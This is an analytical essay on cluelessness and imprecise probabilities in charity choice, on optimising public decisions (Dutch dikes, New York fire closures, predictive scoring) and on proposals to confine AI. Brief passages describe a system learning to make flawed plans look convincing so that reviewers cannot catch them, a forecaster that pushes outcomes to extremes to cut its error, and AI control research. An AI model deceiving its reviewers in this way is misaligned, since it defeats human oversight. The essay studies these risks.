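Mogensen applies this to a choice that looks easy. The Against Malaria Foundation pays for bed nets, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that it saved the life of a young child for about $4,500. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children, at an average cost of about $7,500. One boy who had been treated for leukaemia spent a day in San Francisco as Batman's sidekick. The philosopher Peter Singer says that donors who want to do the most good will prefer to save lives. Mogensen's argument against this runs as follows:

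1. The donor wants to do the most good, counting everyone equally, whenever they live.
2. Nearly all the difference in expected value between the two gifts comes from their long-run effects.
3. The evidence about those effects is thin and points both ways.
4. A rational donor therefore has imprecise probabilities, and the range is wide enough that Make-A-Wish has the higher expected value somewhere in it.
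5. A donor should prefer one option to another only if its expected value is higher throughout the range. This is called the maximality rule.
6. The donor therefore should not prefer the nets. Nor should the donor prefer Make-A-Wish, because the nets do better elsewhere in the range.

The second step relies on how much is at stake in the long run. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has calculated that cutting the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. By that figure, changing the risk by one in ten quadrillion matters as much as one child's life.

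For the third step, Mogensen reviews research on population. Some studies find that parents have fewer children when fewer children die, which offsets the lives saved. Others find that births fall by less than deaths. A larger population could damage the environment, but it could also produce more inventions. Nobody knows whether the net effect would make extinction more or less likely.

Suppose the foreseeable effects favour the nets by 1 unit of good, and the long-run effects add anything from −6 to 7, depending on the probabilities. The difference in expected value then ranges from −5 to 8, so the donor has no preference. As with the church and the marsh, a small improvement does not change this. If the nets did 2 more units of good, the range would be −3 to 10, which still includes both negative and positive values.

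This is a range of differences, which matters because two policies' separate ranges can overlap even when one policy is better at every probability. For example, one policy might be worth between 0 and 10, depending on how the economy grows, and another might always be worth 1 less.

Mogensen admits that the fourth step rests largely on intuition, because there is no good theory of how wide the range of probabilities should be. The fifth step is also open to dispute, and Mogensen claims only that nobody can rule out the maximality rule, on which it relies. That rule permits an option unless a single rival beats it under all admissible probabilities. Another rule permits only options that are best under some admissible probabilities. The two rules agree when there are two options but can differ when there are more. If nets did harm by increasing the population, for example, a family planning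 charity would presumably do more good than Make-A-Wish. If every possible harm had a remedy of this kind, Make-A-Wish would never be best, so the second rule would exclude it, but the maximality rule could still allow it. Mogensen doubts that remedies with well-established effects exist, but is still inclined to believe that Singer's side is right, despite knowing of no decision theory that would show it.

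### Effects that nobody has thought of

In a series of essays in 2025, Anthony DiGiovanni extended the argument about two charities to every choice. The EA Forum held a week of replies to the essays. The forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources it has. *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) lists the replies.

DiGiovanni starts from unawareness rather than disputed probabilities. This includes cases where people can describe a future only in broad terms. A description such as "humans settle space" covers both wonderful and terrible worlds, so it has no definite value to multiply by its probability.

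DiGiovanni therefore replaces expected value with "unawareness-inclusive expected value", which is a set of numbers. To calculate it, a decision-maker lists the futures they can think of and adds a catch-all for the rest. They then list more specific versions of each entry, give each version a value, and calculate an expected value under each of many probability assignments. As in Mogensen's argument, an option is better only if it scores higher under every assignment.

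DiGiovanni's worked example is research on AI control, meaning methods that prevent AI systems from doing serious harm even if they have harmful goals. The table gives one set of guesses about how this research would change the chances of four long-run futures, and two estimates of what those futures are worth.

| Who shapes the long-run future | Change in probability | Value, first estimate | Value, second estimate |
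|---|---|---|---|
| AI outside human control | −2 points | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent humans | +1 point | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans | +0.1 points | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anyone else, or no one | +0.9 points | 0 | 0 |
| Change in expected value | | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |

The research does good if a future under benevolent humans is worth more than 1.42, and harm if it is worth less. DiGiovanni thinks any value from 0.2 to 2 is defensible and concludes that nobody can say whether the research is better than doing nothing.

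However, the result depends heavily on the 0.7 in the first row. If a future under uncontrolled AI is worth only 0.1, the research does good whenever the human future is worth more than 0.22, which covers nearly all of DiGiovanni's range. Someone who thinks 0.7 is absurd can accept the method and still favour the research, at least given these guesses about the probabilities.

### The premise that carries the weight

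In a later summary, DiGiovanni divides the argument into three premises:

- Normative: to justify preferring A to B on impartial grounds, a person needs reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
- Conceptual: people should not give options exact expected values, and should not force themselves to make a best guess when they understand the consequences too coarsely.
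- Empirical: people's understanding of the total consequences is in fact that coarse.

The argument depends most on its empirical premise. A person can accept the other two premises and still prefer the nets, if the nets are better at every probability that person finds reasonable. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill similarly doubt that any reasonable set of probabilities includes one under which work on AI risk saves as little as 0.001 lives per $100.

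DiGiovanni's main evidence for the premise is how often new considerations have reversed earlier judgments. Greaves and MacAskill imagine medieval people who wanted to improve the distant future. They might have tried to spread Christianity by force, without considering the benefits of science. More recently, early warnings about the dangers of AI may have encouraged people to found the companies now building it. These cases show that such judgments can be badly wrong but not how often they are, and DiGiovanni's conclusion covers every pair of options.

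Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, proposes looking for the point at which understanding becomes too coarse by starting with a clear case, such as a button certain to cause a catastrophe, and adding real-world complications one at a time. If DiGiovanni is right, the preference for not pressing the button must become arbitrary before the case resembles any real decision. Buhler leaves open whether it does.

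West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, treats the problem as a shortage of thinking time. Someone may know the relevant facts without having worked out all their implications. Under this model, that person can estimate how much they have missed and keep thinking until the risk is acceptable. That could work for a chess position or a tax reform, but it is less convincing for the distant future, where people also lack many of the facts.

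Elliott Thornley found a way to rank some options even when the range of probabilities is very wide. In an earlier example, the first option was worth 100 in one state and 0 in the other, the second was worth 0 and 100, and the third was worth 45 in both. If the probability of the first state could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, none of the three ranks above another. But tossing a coin to choose between the first two has an expected value of 50 in either state, which beats the third option at every probability. Under DiGiovanni's own rule, the coin toss is therefore better than the third option. Thornley suggests dropping any option that is not best at any probability, and choosing one that is uniquely best at some probability.

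Thornley's essay was among the winners of a competition held for the event, and *Results* (Aldred 2026) collects the judges' comments. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, replied that being best at one probability is very weak support for an option, since the same option may be terrible at another. Staying in a job at a fairly responsible AI company might be such an option. This is a good objection to using Thornley's rule to make decisions, but it does not show that no impartial preference is ever justified.

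### Best guesses

The most direct way to reject the conceptual premise is to insist, like Elga, that a rational person has exact probabilities. The difference between the two charities is then a single number, and its sign settles the choice. DiGiovanni objects that any exact number would be arbitrary. DiGiovanni accepts that the ends of a range are somewhat arbitrary too, but a range at least is no more precise than the evidence supports. Exact probabilities would give each donor an answer, but one careful donor might arrive at −5 and another at 8, and neither could show that the other was mistaken.

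A related reply is that people have to choose something, so they may as well follow their best guess. DiGiovanni answers that having to choose is not a reason to choose one option over another. Someone might argue that best guesses are better than chance, as superforecasters' guesses are on questions they cannot model in detail. But those questions concern familiar kinds of events within a year or so, and forecasters learn from their scores. Nobody has scored a forecast of the total value of the future. Even if such guesses carry a little information, it might only shift the range from −5 to 8 up to −4.5 to 8.5, which still includes zero.

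Magnus Vinding, another winner, proposed replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a score. One of Vinding's formulas takes the difference between the midpoints of the two options' ranges and divides it by the sum of half their widths. If the nets are worth between −1 and 9 and the wishes between 1 and 4, the midpoints are 4 and 2.5 and the half-widths are 5 and 1.5. The score is 1.5 / 6.5, or 0.23 in favour of the nets. A score above 1 would mean that the ranges did not overlap. Using a score fits the sensible thought that one probability among thousands that doesn't support a preference should not cancel it altogether. DiGiovanni doubts that it helps in practice, because the ends of the ranges are so vague. If the nets' lowest value were −5 instead of −1, the score would fall to −0.06 and favour the wishes.

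### Cancelling out and setting aside

Perhaps the effects that nobody has thought of cancel, since people don't know which way they point. This assumption of symmetry is reasonable for the bus stop but not for the nets, where people already have evidence on both sides, such as the population studies, and no reason to think that it balances exactly. Greaves and DiGiovanni both make this point. DiGiovanni also argues that discovering a new consideration changes what one should expect of those still undiscovered, which breaks the balance. That argument is weak on its own, because looking at a tossed coin also breaks the balance between heads and tails, but it was still right to treat them as equally likely before looking.

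A more promising idea, which its supporters call "bracketing", is to set aside the effects one cannot assess and decide by the rest. They claim only that the effects set aside give no reason either way, not that those effects add up to zero. Under this approach, one would decide about the nets by the lives they save.

The result depends on how one groups the effects. Suppose a jetty would move sand from one of two beach hotels to the other. The hotel that gained sand would gain 10, the other would lose 5, and each hotel's chance of being the one that gains could be anything from 10% to 90%. A café would also lose 1 for certain. The expected effect on each hotel ranges from −3.5 to 8.5, so it could be positive or negative. "Bottom-up" bracketing considers each business separately. Only the effect on the café is clearly positive or negative, and it is negative, so this method rejects the jetty.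 "Top-down" bracketing uses the largest group for which the total expected effect is clearly positive or negative. The three businesses together gain 10 − 5 − 1 = 4 wherever the sand goes, so this method accepts the jetty.

One of the winning essays defends the bottom-up version, arguing that reasons to help come from individual people. In comments Aldred published, DiGiovanni was persuaded that this version has more in its favor, but doubted that it would give guidance in practice. A donation for nets may be clearly good for some people in the distant future and clearly bad for others, and nobody knows how the benefits and harms balance. Mogensen raised a further problem about who counts as the same person. If "Twiggy" names whoever would end up best off under one option, the other option may be certain to be worse for Twiggy, even though nobody knows who Twiggy is.

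### Must an impartial person count everything?

Other essays reject the normative premise. Nicholaos Jones, one of the philosophers on the EA Forum list, points out that "impartial" has other meanings. A judge is impartial if competent, diligent and free from bias, and a ranking of outcomes is impartial if it doesn't depend on who gets which benefit. Neither meaning requires anyone to consider all possible consequences. This is correct, but it won't satisfy a utilitarian, who considers distant effects because they matter in themselves, not merely to be called impartial.

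Marc Moffett argues that people act altruistically if they aim at the good and use all the guidance available to them, even if they have to toss a coin in the end. The donor has guidance about near-term benefits, so the donor should prefer the nets. This is a reasonable standard for judging donors, but DiGiovanni asks whether the nets are the better choice, and a conscientious donor may not know.

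An entrant writing as tuvia compares the altruist to a weak chess player, who can have good reasons for a move, such as defending the king, without knowing what a grandmaster would play. DiGiovanni argues that rules of thumb justify a choice only if there is reason to think they track the total consequences. Chess players can tell from the results of millions of games that defending the king helps, but nobody has a comparable record of the total effects of charity.

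The competition received 76 essays. The judges withheld the largest prize, worth up to $50,000, and reported that the winning essays had not significantly changed their minds. This is weak evidence that the argument is sound, because two of the three judges were DiGiovanni and Mogensen.

### How far the argument reaches

*A case for ignoring unawareness* (2026) starts from the natural reaction that, if the argument is right, no choice is better than any other, so people may as well assume it is wrong. DiGiovanni replies that the argument removes only one kind of reason. People can still have reasons to be honest, to show compassion or to look after those close to them, and they should decide by those reasons if impartial reasoning about total consequences gives no guidance. Nor does the argument favour doing nothing, because the total consequences of doing nothing are just as obscure.

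DiGiovanni also exempts ordinary goals. A person can be confident that a sandwich will not kill them, because they understand sandwiches and have eaten many before. The town's council can be less confident than that person about the consequences of its choice, but more confident than the utilitarian. Engineers understand walls well and the effects of buy-outs less well, and the river water example showed that a single missing state can overturn the ranking. But the council could at least ask whether that state was likely enough to matter.

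Even Mogensen's strict rule can give the council an answer, because the high wall beats the buy-out by between 11.7 and 16 million across the range of probabilities that the council's members accepted earlier. Suppose the council also has to count everyone who will live in the next ten thousand years, and the effects on them could favour either project by up to a billion. The wall's lead then ranges from about −988 to 1,016 million, so the rule no longer gives an answer.

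Some economists would prevent this by giving later effects less weight simply because they are later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a death in 500 years counts for less than a two-millionth of a death today. Most philosophers reject this kind of discounting, and a person who counts all consequences equally cannot use it.

A council can limit its concerns more simply, because residents elected it to look after the town for a few decades. A utilitarian councillor cannot rely on that mandate so easily. The councillor might say that the world goes best when each council looks after its own town, but that is a claim about total consequences, so DiGiovanni's argument applies to it too. A councillor who thinks officials owe something to the people who elected them does not need that claim.

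## Public decisions turned into optimisation problems

A council begins to turn an open problem into a closed one when it limits its concerns to one town and a few decades. It usually completes the change by choosing a measure of success, dropping whatever nobody can measure, and finding the option that scores best.

In an early example from the Great Depression, researchers looked for the cheapest diet that would keep an American healthy. Reboot's *How We Became (Ir)rational* reports that the answer cost less than $40 a year and consisted of flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and navy beans. This diet solved the problem as stated, which included prices and nutrients but not taste. An analyst could add limits on cabbage and then on beans, but would have to judge what people will put up with, because the mathematics doesn't supply those limits.

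### How high to build a dike

In February 1953 the sea broke through the dikes of the south-western Netherlands and killed more than 1,800 people. Until a few decades earlier, engineers had built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record. But tide records showed no practical upper limit to the height of a flood, so even a very high dike would leave some chance of flooding. The government's advisers asked the mathematician David van Dantzig how much protection was worth buying.

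Van Dantzig (1956), in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, balanced the cost of building against the losses that floods would still cause. In the simplest version, raising the dike costs k per metre, and X is the number of metres added. The yearly probability of a flood is P at the present height and shrinks to P·e^(−aX) at the new one, where a describes how quickly high tides become rarer. A flood destroys property worth V, so the expected loss each year is PV·e^(−aX). If d is the discount rate, the losses of all future years are worth that amount divided by d today. The total cost is therefore

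C(X) = kX + (PV/d)·e^(−aX)

The first term rises with the height of the dike and the second falls. The total is lowest where one more centimetre costs exactly as much as it saves:

k = (aPV/d)·e^(−aX), so X = (1/a)·ln(aPV/(kd))

Suppose a = 3, P = 0.01 and d = 0.04, and, in millions, V = 10,000 and k = 100. Then X = (1/3)·ln(75), or about 1.44 metres.

| Metres added | Building cost | Expected flood losses | Total | Yearly chance of a flood |
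|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 124 | 224 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1.44 | 144 | 33 | 177 | 1 in 7,500 |
| 2 | 200 | 6 | 206 | 1 in 40,000 |

Because of the logarithm, large mistakes in the inputs have small effects on the answer, which is rare in social problems. Doubling V adds only 23 centimetres to the best height, so experts can disagree widely about the damage and still recommend nearly the same height for the dike.

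The same feature made it hard to take account of deaths. Van Dantzig found that any price for a life that seemed acceptable at the time would barely raise the dike, and he thought it absurd to add a centimetre for human lives. He suggested doubling the material losses as an experiment to allow for deaths. He calculated that this would value each life lost in 1953 at about 100,000 guilders, though the losses and deaths in his paper imply nearly a million. He left the final multiplier to "the responsible authorities rather than [...] scientists".

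Van Dantzig also noted that nobody knew what interest rates would be over several centuries, and questioned whether expected losses were the right guide to a risk that a country faces so rarely. Using the most pessimistic value for every input gave a dike height of 6.73 metres, compared with the existing 4.25 metres. Van Dantzig thought that combination too pessimistic and judged about 6 metres to be safe enough.

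### From one dike to a national standard

The calculation led to a standard of one flood in 10,000 years for Central Holland, the richest and most populous area. Kind (2014), in *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands*, describes how officials then set the other standards. Along the coast, they compared each area's potential damage with Central Holland's but ignored the cost of the dikes. Along the rivers, a later committee worried that dike building was harming the landscape, so it considered only two standards, one flood in 500 years and one in 1,250, and chose the second. Most of the standards in Dutch law therefore did not come from an optimisation.

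*Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas* (Eijgenraam, 2006) showed that the original formula was "both incomplete and wrong" for a growing economy. The formula restored the same flood probability each time the dike was raised. But if the property behind the dike doubles in value, the same probability means twice the expected loss, while the cost of preventing it has not changed. The best policy keeps the expected loss within fixed limits, so the flood probability has to fall as the country gets richer. The policy must also specify when to build. Because each project has large fixed costs, it is cheaper to raise a dike substantially every few decades than a little every year.

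In 2008 a Dutch government committee recommended making every flood-protection standard at least ten times stricter, without comparing costs and benefits. The government had already begun a project in 2006 to update the standards, with a full cost-benefit analysis. The project team's own account, *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding*, reports that stricter standards were worth their cost in only three regions. The team estimated that the 2008 proposal would have cost €11.5 billion and that its own plan would cost about €7.8 billion less. The responsible minister accepted the results in 2012 as a basis for legislation.

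Those savings are measured against a proposal whose value nobody had tested, and count as savings only if the cheaper plan protects people well enough. The analysis valued a life at about €7 million, using a survey of households. It valued damage to nature at only 2% to 6% of material losses, because the one available study counted little beyond repairs. It left out ways of limiting the damage once a flood has begun. It also added 8% to material losses because people dislike catastrophic risks, assuming that the government would pay for 75% of the damage, though no law requires it to pay anything. If the government paid for half, the addition would be 41%.

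Kind's team ran 10,000 simulations with different inputs. If the best estimate for an area was one flood in 2,000 years, the 80% range typically ran from 1,000 to 5,000 years. The ranking of the areas varied much less than the estimates, which was enough to show that the rivers needed more attention than much of the coast. Van Dantzig had assumed that dikes fail when water rises above a critical level, which left out water tunnelling underneath. Later research found that this was a bigger danger than engineers had thought. The actual chance of a flood was on average two to five times what the legal standards suggested.

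The flood standard that is best for the whole country can also seem unfair to a particular place. A flood in the Betuwe, a large river area, would cause about €70 billion of damage, more than ten times as much as one around the small town of Zutphen. Yet the analysis allows a yearly flood chance of 1 in 2,700 in the Betuwe and only 1 in 8,700 in Zutphen, because making floods ten times rarer would cost €850 million in the Betuwe and €35 million in Zutphen. The Dutch standards that took effect in 2017 combine such calculations with a limit set by politicians, who promised that nobody behind a dike should face a yearly risk of drowning above 1 in 100,000. The calculated standards have to stay within that limit.

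### Fire companies in New York

Alarms to New York City's fire department roughly tripled during the 1960s, and the city was short of money. Mayor John Lindsay turned to RAND, and together they set up the New York City-RAND Institute in 1969. Its analysts wanted to measure the lives and property that fire companies saved, but they could not reliably connect those to where the companies were stationed, so they measured how quickly fire engines arrived.

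The average distance from a fire to the nearest available engine is roughly proportional to √(A/N), where A is the area of the district and N is the number of engines free to respond. Closing one engine company therefore increases the average distance by about 3% in a district with 16 free engines, and by about 15% in a district of the same size with four. A city that must save money and judges its fire service by response distance will look for savings in districts where firehouses are close together. In New York, many of those districts were poor and had the most fires.

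The calculation depends on how many engines are free. If half of the 16 are usually out at other fires, losing one company reduces the number available from eight to seven and lengthens the average trip by 7%. The institute had models that allowed for this, but the journalist Joe Flood argues in his 2010 book *The Fires* that the model behind the closures assumed that companies would be waiting in their firehouses and that traffic would not slow them down. Average response time also gives no extra weight to a fire that might spread to the next building or lead the remaining tenants to leave.

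From 1972 the city disbanded some companies and moved others, partly based on this work. Flood reports that 44 of the 289 census tracts in the Bronx lost more than half their buildings to fire and abandonment during the 1970s. The public health researchers Deborah and Rodrick Wallace argue in *A Plague on Your Houses* (1998) that the cuts let fire spread from block to block like an infection and drove hundreds of thousands of people from their homes.

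How much of this was due to the models is still disputed. Alarms were rising steeply before the first closure. Landlords were abandoning buildings, banks were refusing to lend in the same districts, and other American cities lost whole neighbourhoods too. The city's financial crisis of 1975 forced further cuts that had little to do with any model, and Flood says that officials spared firehouses in politically powerful areas whatever the analysis recommended. The closures plausibly made many fires worse, but the size of the effect is unknown because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. There is stronger support for the narrower criticism that the city monitored response times, which could look acceptable while a neighbourhood burned down.

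The Dutch analysts had an advantage because their measure included the damage the dikes were meant to prevent, while the New York analysts used a substitute for damage. The two clients also had different aims. The Dutch government asked how much safety to buy and left the value of a life open to public argument. New York's mayor needed to cut spending, so a model that showed where cuts would lengthen trips least was bound to appeal to him.

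### When people respond to the measure

A substitute can also stop working because people rely on it. Writing in 1975 about British attempts to control the money supply, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once a government uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its better-known wording, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target.

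England set its ambulance services a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported in 2006 that some services' records showed many arrivals just inside eight minutes and very few just outside. Those records had come to reflect how staff filled in forms as well as how quickly ambulances arrived.

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained why statistical models of the economy are prone to a similar failure. The models estimate how people behaved under past policies. But people take policy into account when they decide what to do, so a new policy can change the relationships the models rely on. For example, past data may show that unemployment falls when inflation rises, because firms mistake a general rise in prices for higher demand for their own goods and hire more workers. If a government creates inflation to reduce unemployment,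 firms will come to expect it and no longer hire more workers in response.

The Dutch calculations have held up better than most models of society, partly because the sea does not respond to policy. But a new dike can change where people build, because it makes the land behind it seem safe. Researchers who study natural hazards call this the "levee effect". If the dike in the example above led V to double, the 1.44 metres would be 23 centimetres too low.

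Computer scientists now study predictions that change the data they are later judged against. Juan Perdomo and three colleagues named this "performative prediction" in 2020. In an earlier example, when the council published a forecast that a share f of households would accept a buy-out, a share 0.2 + 0.6f accepted, so a forecast of 30% led 38% to accept. If the council publishes 38% as its next forecast in the same situation, about 43% will accept, and further rounds will approach 50%, where the forecast comes true. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast "performatively stable". They prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable forecast if people's reactions are weak enough and the measure of error has a suitable shape. In the buy-out example, if acceptance rose by more than one point for each point added to the forecast, repeated forecasts would move away from the stable value.

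A stable forecast may not have the smallest error. Suppose the forecaster's error is the average squared gap between f and each household's answer, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. At the stable forecast of 50%, the error is 0.25. If the forecaster announces that nobody will accept, 20% will, and the error is 0.20. Announcing that everybody will accept also gives an error of 0.20, because 80% then accept. A system that learned to reduce its error by taking account of its own influence would therefore push the town towards one extreme or the other, though nobody had asked for that.

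### Deciding about people by predicting them

Many organisations now make decisions about individuals by choosing an outcome, such as a new arrest, an unpaid loan or a resignation, training a model to predict it, and acting on each person's score. Officials then don't have to defend a rule of their own, because whichever formula predicts best becomes the policy. Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan call this "predictive optimisation" and set out seven objections to it in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They quote developers who advertise how little human involvement there is, such as the lender Upstart, which says that software alone makes more than 75% of its loan decisions.

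The first objection is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Suppose one group of families has a 30% risk of eviction, which a visit from an adviser would reduce to 27%, and another has a 15% risk, which a visit would reduce to 5%. Visiting 100 families in the first group would prevent three evictions, while visiting 100 in the second would prevent ten. An agency that ranks families by risk will choose the first group even if its predictions are perfect.

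The outcome in the data may also differ from the one that matters. A widely used American health programme chose patients for extra care by predicting how much their care would cost. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, so Black patients got lower scores. Watson, Mökander and Floridi (2024), in *Competing narratives in AI ethics*, cite simulations in which correcting this would nearly triple the number of Black patients who received extra care.

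Three more objections concern the predictions. The people in the training data often differ from the people the model is used on. Social outcomes are hard to predict, as the Fragile Families Challenge showed. And adjusting a formula can't remove every difference in how well it works for different groups, because some of these differences come from how the groups have been treated. The last two concern how people react to the scores. An applicant should be able to challenge a decision, but reviewing an appeal properly takes up the staff time that the software was supposed to save. Applicants may also change what the model measures without changing the outcome it is meant to predict.

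Most of these objections apply to human officials too. Officials also predict badly, and some applicants have always known how to impress them. In the 1950s the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies in which simple statistical rules predicted outcomes such as success in training at least as well as experts did. The weakness of a score is therefore not evidence that a caseworker would do better. Watson and colleagues complain that sceptics often blame technology for faults that exist in most large organisations. But the objections about decisions and about the wrong outcome don't depend on who predicts better. A more accurate forecast of medical costs would have left the health programme just as unfair, and probably harder to challenge.

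### Recht's boundary

In *The Irrational Decision*, published in March 2026, the computer scientist Benjamin Recht tries to say where this kind of optimisation belongs. He admires its use in suitable settings, such as chip design. Chip designers restricted themselves to a set of standard parts, which turned an impossibly complicated layout problem into one that a computer could handle. The resulting faster chips could then run better optimisation programs. But chips, as Recht puts it, were "hermetically sealed and perfectly controlled", whereas societies contain people. The political scientist Henry Farrell quotes Recht's description of chips in a favourable review, *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them*.

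In Recht's account, a machine can take over a task when people can clearly state the actions, outcomes, measurements and standard of success. A fair contest between people and machines needs a clear outcome and good data, which are also the conditions in which machines do best. A long run of victories for machines is therefore weak evidence of how well they would make decisions that nobody can score. This is a good reason not to treat success in forecasting tournaments as evidence that AI can plan a town. It does not show that people plan towns well, because their decisions are just as hard to score.

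Politics falls outside Recht's boundary because people disagree about what to aim for. Farrell gives the example of a city that can afford either a playground or a fire station, and quotes Recht's statement in another text that "we can't optimize a trade-off." In a review of *The Irrational Decision*, Bultheel (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the last chapter, that automation is limited because some goals are not unique or cannot be expressed in numbers.

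It is hard to tell in advance which side of the boundary a problem falls on. On Farrell's reading, the only sure way to find out whether machine learning suits a problem is to build a system that works, and engineers keep finding ways to make new problems suitable. The boundary also has little to do with computers, since anyone with a table of logarithms could have solved van Dantzig's equation.

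Language models such as ChatGPT pose another difficulty because they answer questions for which nobody has stated an objective. Engineers build the models by optimisation, but most people use them like a consultant, asking for advice in ordinary, ambiguous language. In *The Rationality of the Language Machines* (2026), Recht argues that running a life or a business on such advice is "closer to a magic eight ball than to a linear program". This comparison understates what the models can do, such as spotting a gap in a flood plan or explaining what each side in a dispute wants. But Recht is right that their advice lacks the guarantee that a solved optimisation problem provides. The need for a clear objective also no longer keeps computers out of politics, because a council can ask a model for a recommendation without ever deciding what it wants.

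### Hullman's defence

In October 2025, five months before Recht's book came out, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman defended formal models in a post titled *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory*. She was answering a broader group of critics, who dismiss decision theory because real decisions are messy. Hullman treats the theory as a benchmark. An ideal decision-maker with the same information sets an upper limit on how well anyone could have done, and the gap between that limit and how well people did can show whether they lacked information or used it badly.

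Hullman agrees that nobody should use decision theory where nobody can define what counts as a good result. But Hullman argues that people who reject it for this reason usually go on to call some decisions better than others, and so assume an objective without stating it. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) examine this problem in research on how people decide with the help of AI, in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*. According to the post, many such studies judge participants' decisions without clearly defining what the participants were meant to achieve.

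This is a fair complaint about experiments, but Hullman goes too far in saying that one should not evaluate decisions at all without a defined standard. A tenant can object to the procedure if the city closed the local firehouse without consulting residents. Someone can also see that one plan is worse than another in every respect without knowing how to weigh them against each other. Both judgments rely on standards, but neither requires a single quantity to maximise.

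When people disagree about goals, Hullman suggests trying several objectives and comparing the results. Suppose that each year Farrell's playground would attract 20,000 visits and the fire station would prevent five serious fires. The station is the better choice if preventing a serious fire is worth more than 4,000 visits. This does not settle the argument, so Recht is right that the city cannot resolve it by optimising. But residents who had been arguing about whether children matter more than shops would at least know what they had to decide, and some might find that they agreed.

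A study of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, shows how this can work. In the comments on *Against shallow anti-rational humanism*, a post by the statistician Andrew Gelman supporting Hullman, one of Gelman's co-authors describes their analysis of when householders should test for the gas and pay to remove it. Householders differ in how much they would spend to reduce a small risk of death, so the analysis finds the best decision for different amounts. The co-author adds that a more complicated problem would be too hard to analyse fully, but that trying still shows which facts and values matter most.

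Hullman and Recht disagree less than they seem to. Hullman mainly defends models that help people think, while Recht mainly attacks the use of models to replace political choice. They differ more over what happens when an institution adopts a model. Hullman expects a formal statement to expose its assumptions. The writer Dan Davies, reviewing Recht's book in *everything is a nail, or at least it ought to be*, expects it to hide them. He argues that once someone has chosen the measure, any departure from the model's answer looks like a mistake by definition, so whoever chooses the measure can tilt the result undetected.

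The Dutch and New York cases suggest that this depends on who can check the model. Van Dantzig published the formula and listed its doubtful inputs, but it took half a century for Eijgenraam, an economist at a government institute, to publish the correction. Few Bronx residents could have examined a response-time model while the city was deciding which firehouses to close. It might have been more useful to tell them what the model assumed about busy engines and how the list of closures would change if that assumption was wrong.

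## Proposals to keep AI to closed technical domains

Recht would limit one method, optimisation, to problems whose goals people can state. Other writers propose confinement, which means limiting AI itself to closed technical domains by design, rule or law. They differ on whether to restrict what a system learns from, the problems it works on, how powerful it becomes or what people use it for.

Some proposals are based on the claim that AI cannot handle open social problems, and others on the moral claim that people should not hand such problems to AI even if it can. Better AI could refute the first claim but not the second.

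### Training without people

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), the AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant asked their colleagues to work on advanced AI that does not model people. They used "human model" to mean anything a system learns about what people want, how they think or what they will approve of.

The main example is a system that designs public transport for a new city. Its makers first run it on invented cities and judge whether the plans look good. If the system has learned nothing about people, a plan that looks good probably is good. But if it has learned what people approve of, it may produce plans that only look good, and the makers' judgment is no longer an independent check.

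Suppose 80% of the system's plans are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 25% of the bad ones. An approved plan then has a 94% chance of being good. If the system learns to make its bad plans look as convincing as its good ones, the reviewers will approve 90% of both. An approved plan then has an 80% chance of being good, the same as before review.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worried about programming errors. A system that pursued the opposite of its goal by mistake would probably do less harm if the goal was to solve puzzles than if it was to satisfy human values. They admitted that human models would be hard to avoid. Public transport, for example, is for people, so it is difficult even to describe the task without describing them. People who supervise a system's reasoning during training will also teach it something about themselves. It was also unclear how anyone would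 use a superb theorem prover to bring about a better future.

In 2020 another safety researcher, Evan Hubinger, described a similar approach called "STEM AI" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in those fields and inspect its internals to check that it was not reasoning about anything else. It could work on protein folding or nanotechnology, and might help cure major diseases. But Hubinger noted that such a model might still create a second one that did reason about the outside world. It also could not help make other AI systems safe, because that requires reasoning about people. The world could therefore gain powerful new technology without learning how to control AI.

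STEM AI could calculate the strength of the town's sea wall but could not predict how many families would accept a buy-out. Hubinger, like Kumar and Garrabrant, wanted to keep knowledge of people out of AI because a system could use it to deceive them, not because lists of outcomes are incomplete.

Both ideas are now mainly of historical interest, because the developers of the leading models did the opposite. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. Developers first train a language model to predict huge quantities of writing by people of every kind, then train it to give answers that people rate highly. Some specialised systems, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, are closer to what Hubinger had in mind. But the general assistants that most people now think of as AI learn about people from the start.

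### Tasks that demand judgment

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum made the best-known moral case for keeping AI to closed technical domains in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Ten years earlier he had published ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. He was alarmed when some psychiatrists suggested that such programs might treat patients.

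Weizenbaum argued that people should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom. The AI pioneer John McCarthy had asked what judges know that nobody could tell a computer, and thought the answer was "nothing". Weizenbaum thought this was the wrong question. A computer might sometimes reach the correct verdict, but on grounds that no human should accept, because it had never lived a human life.

No improvement in AI can refute Weizenbaum's argument, but the argument is hard to apply because people disagree about which tasks demand wisdom. It is also stronger against handing over a decision than against taking advice. A judge who asks an AI system to look for overlooked precedents still has to decide the case, and a council that asks one what its flood plan has missed still has to decide what to do about flooding. Weizenbaum might have answered that people soon defer to machines they do not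 understand. That is a real danger, but how often it happens is an empirical question.

### The argument from complex systems

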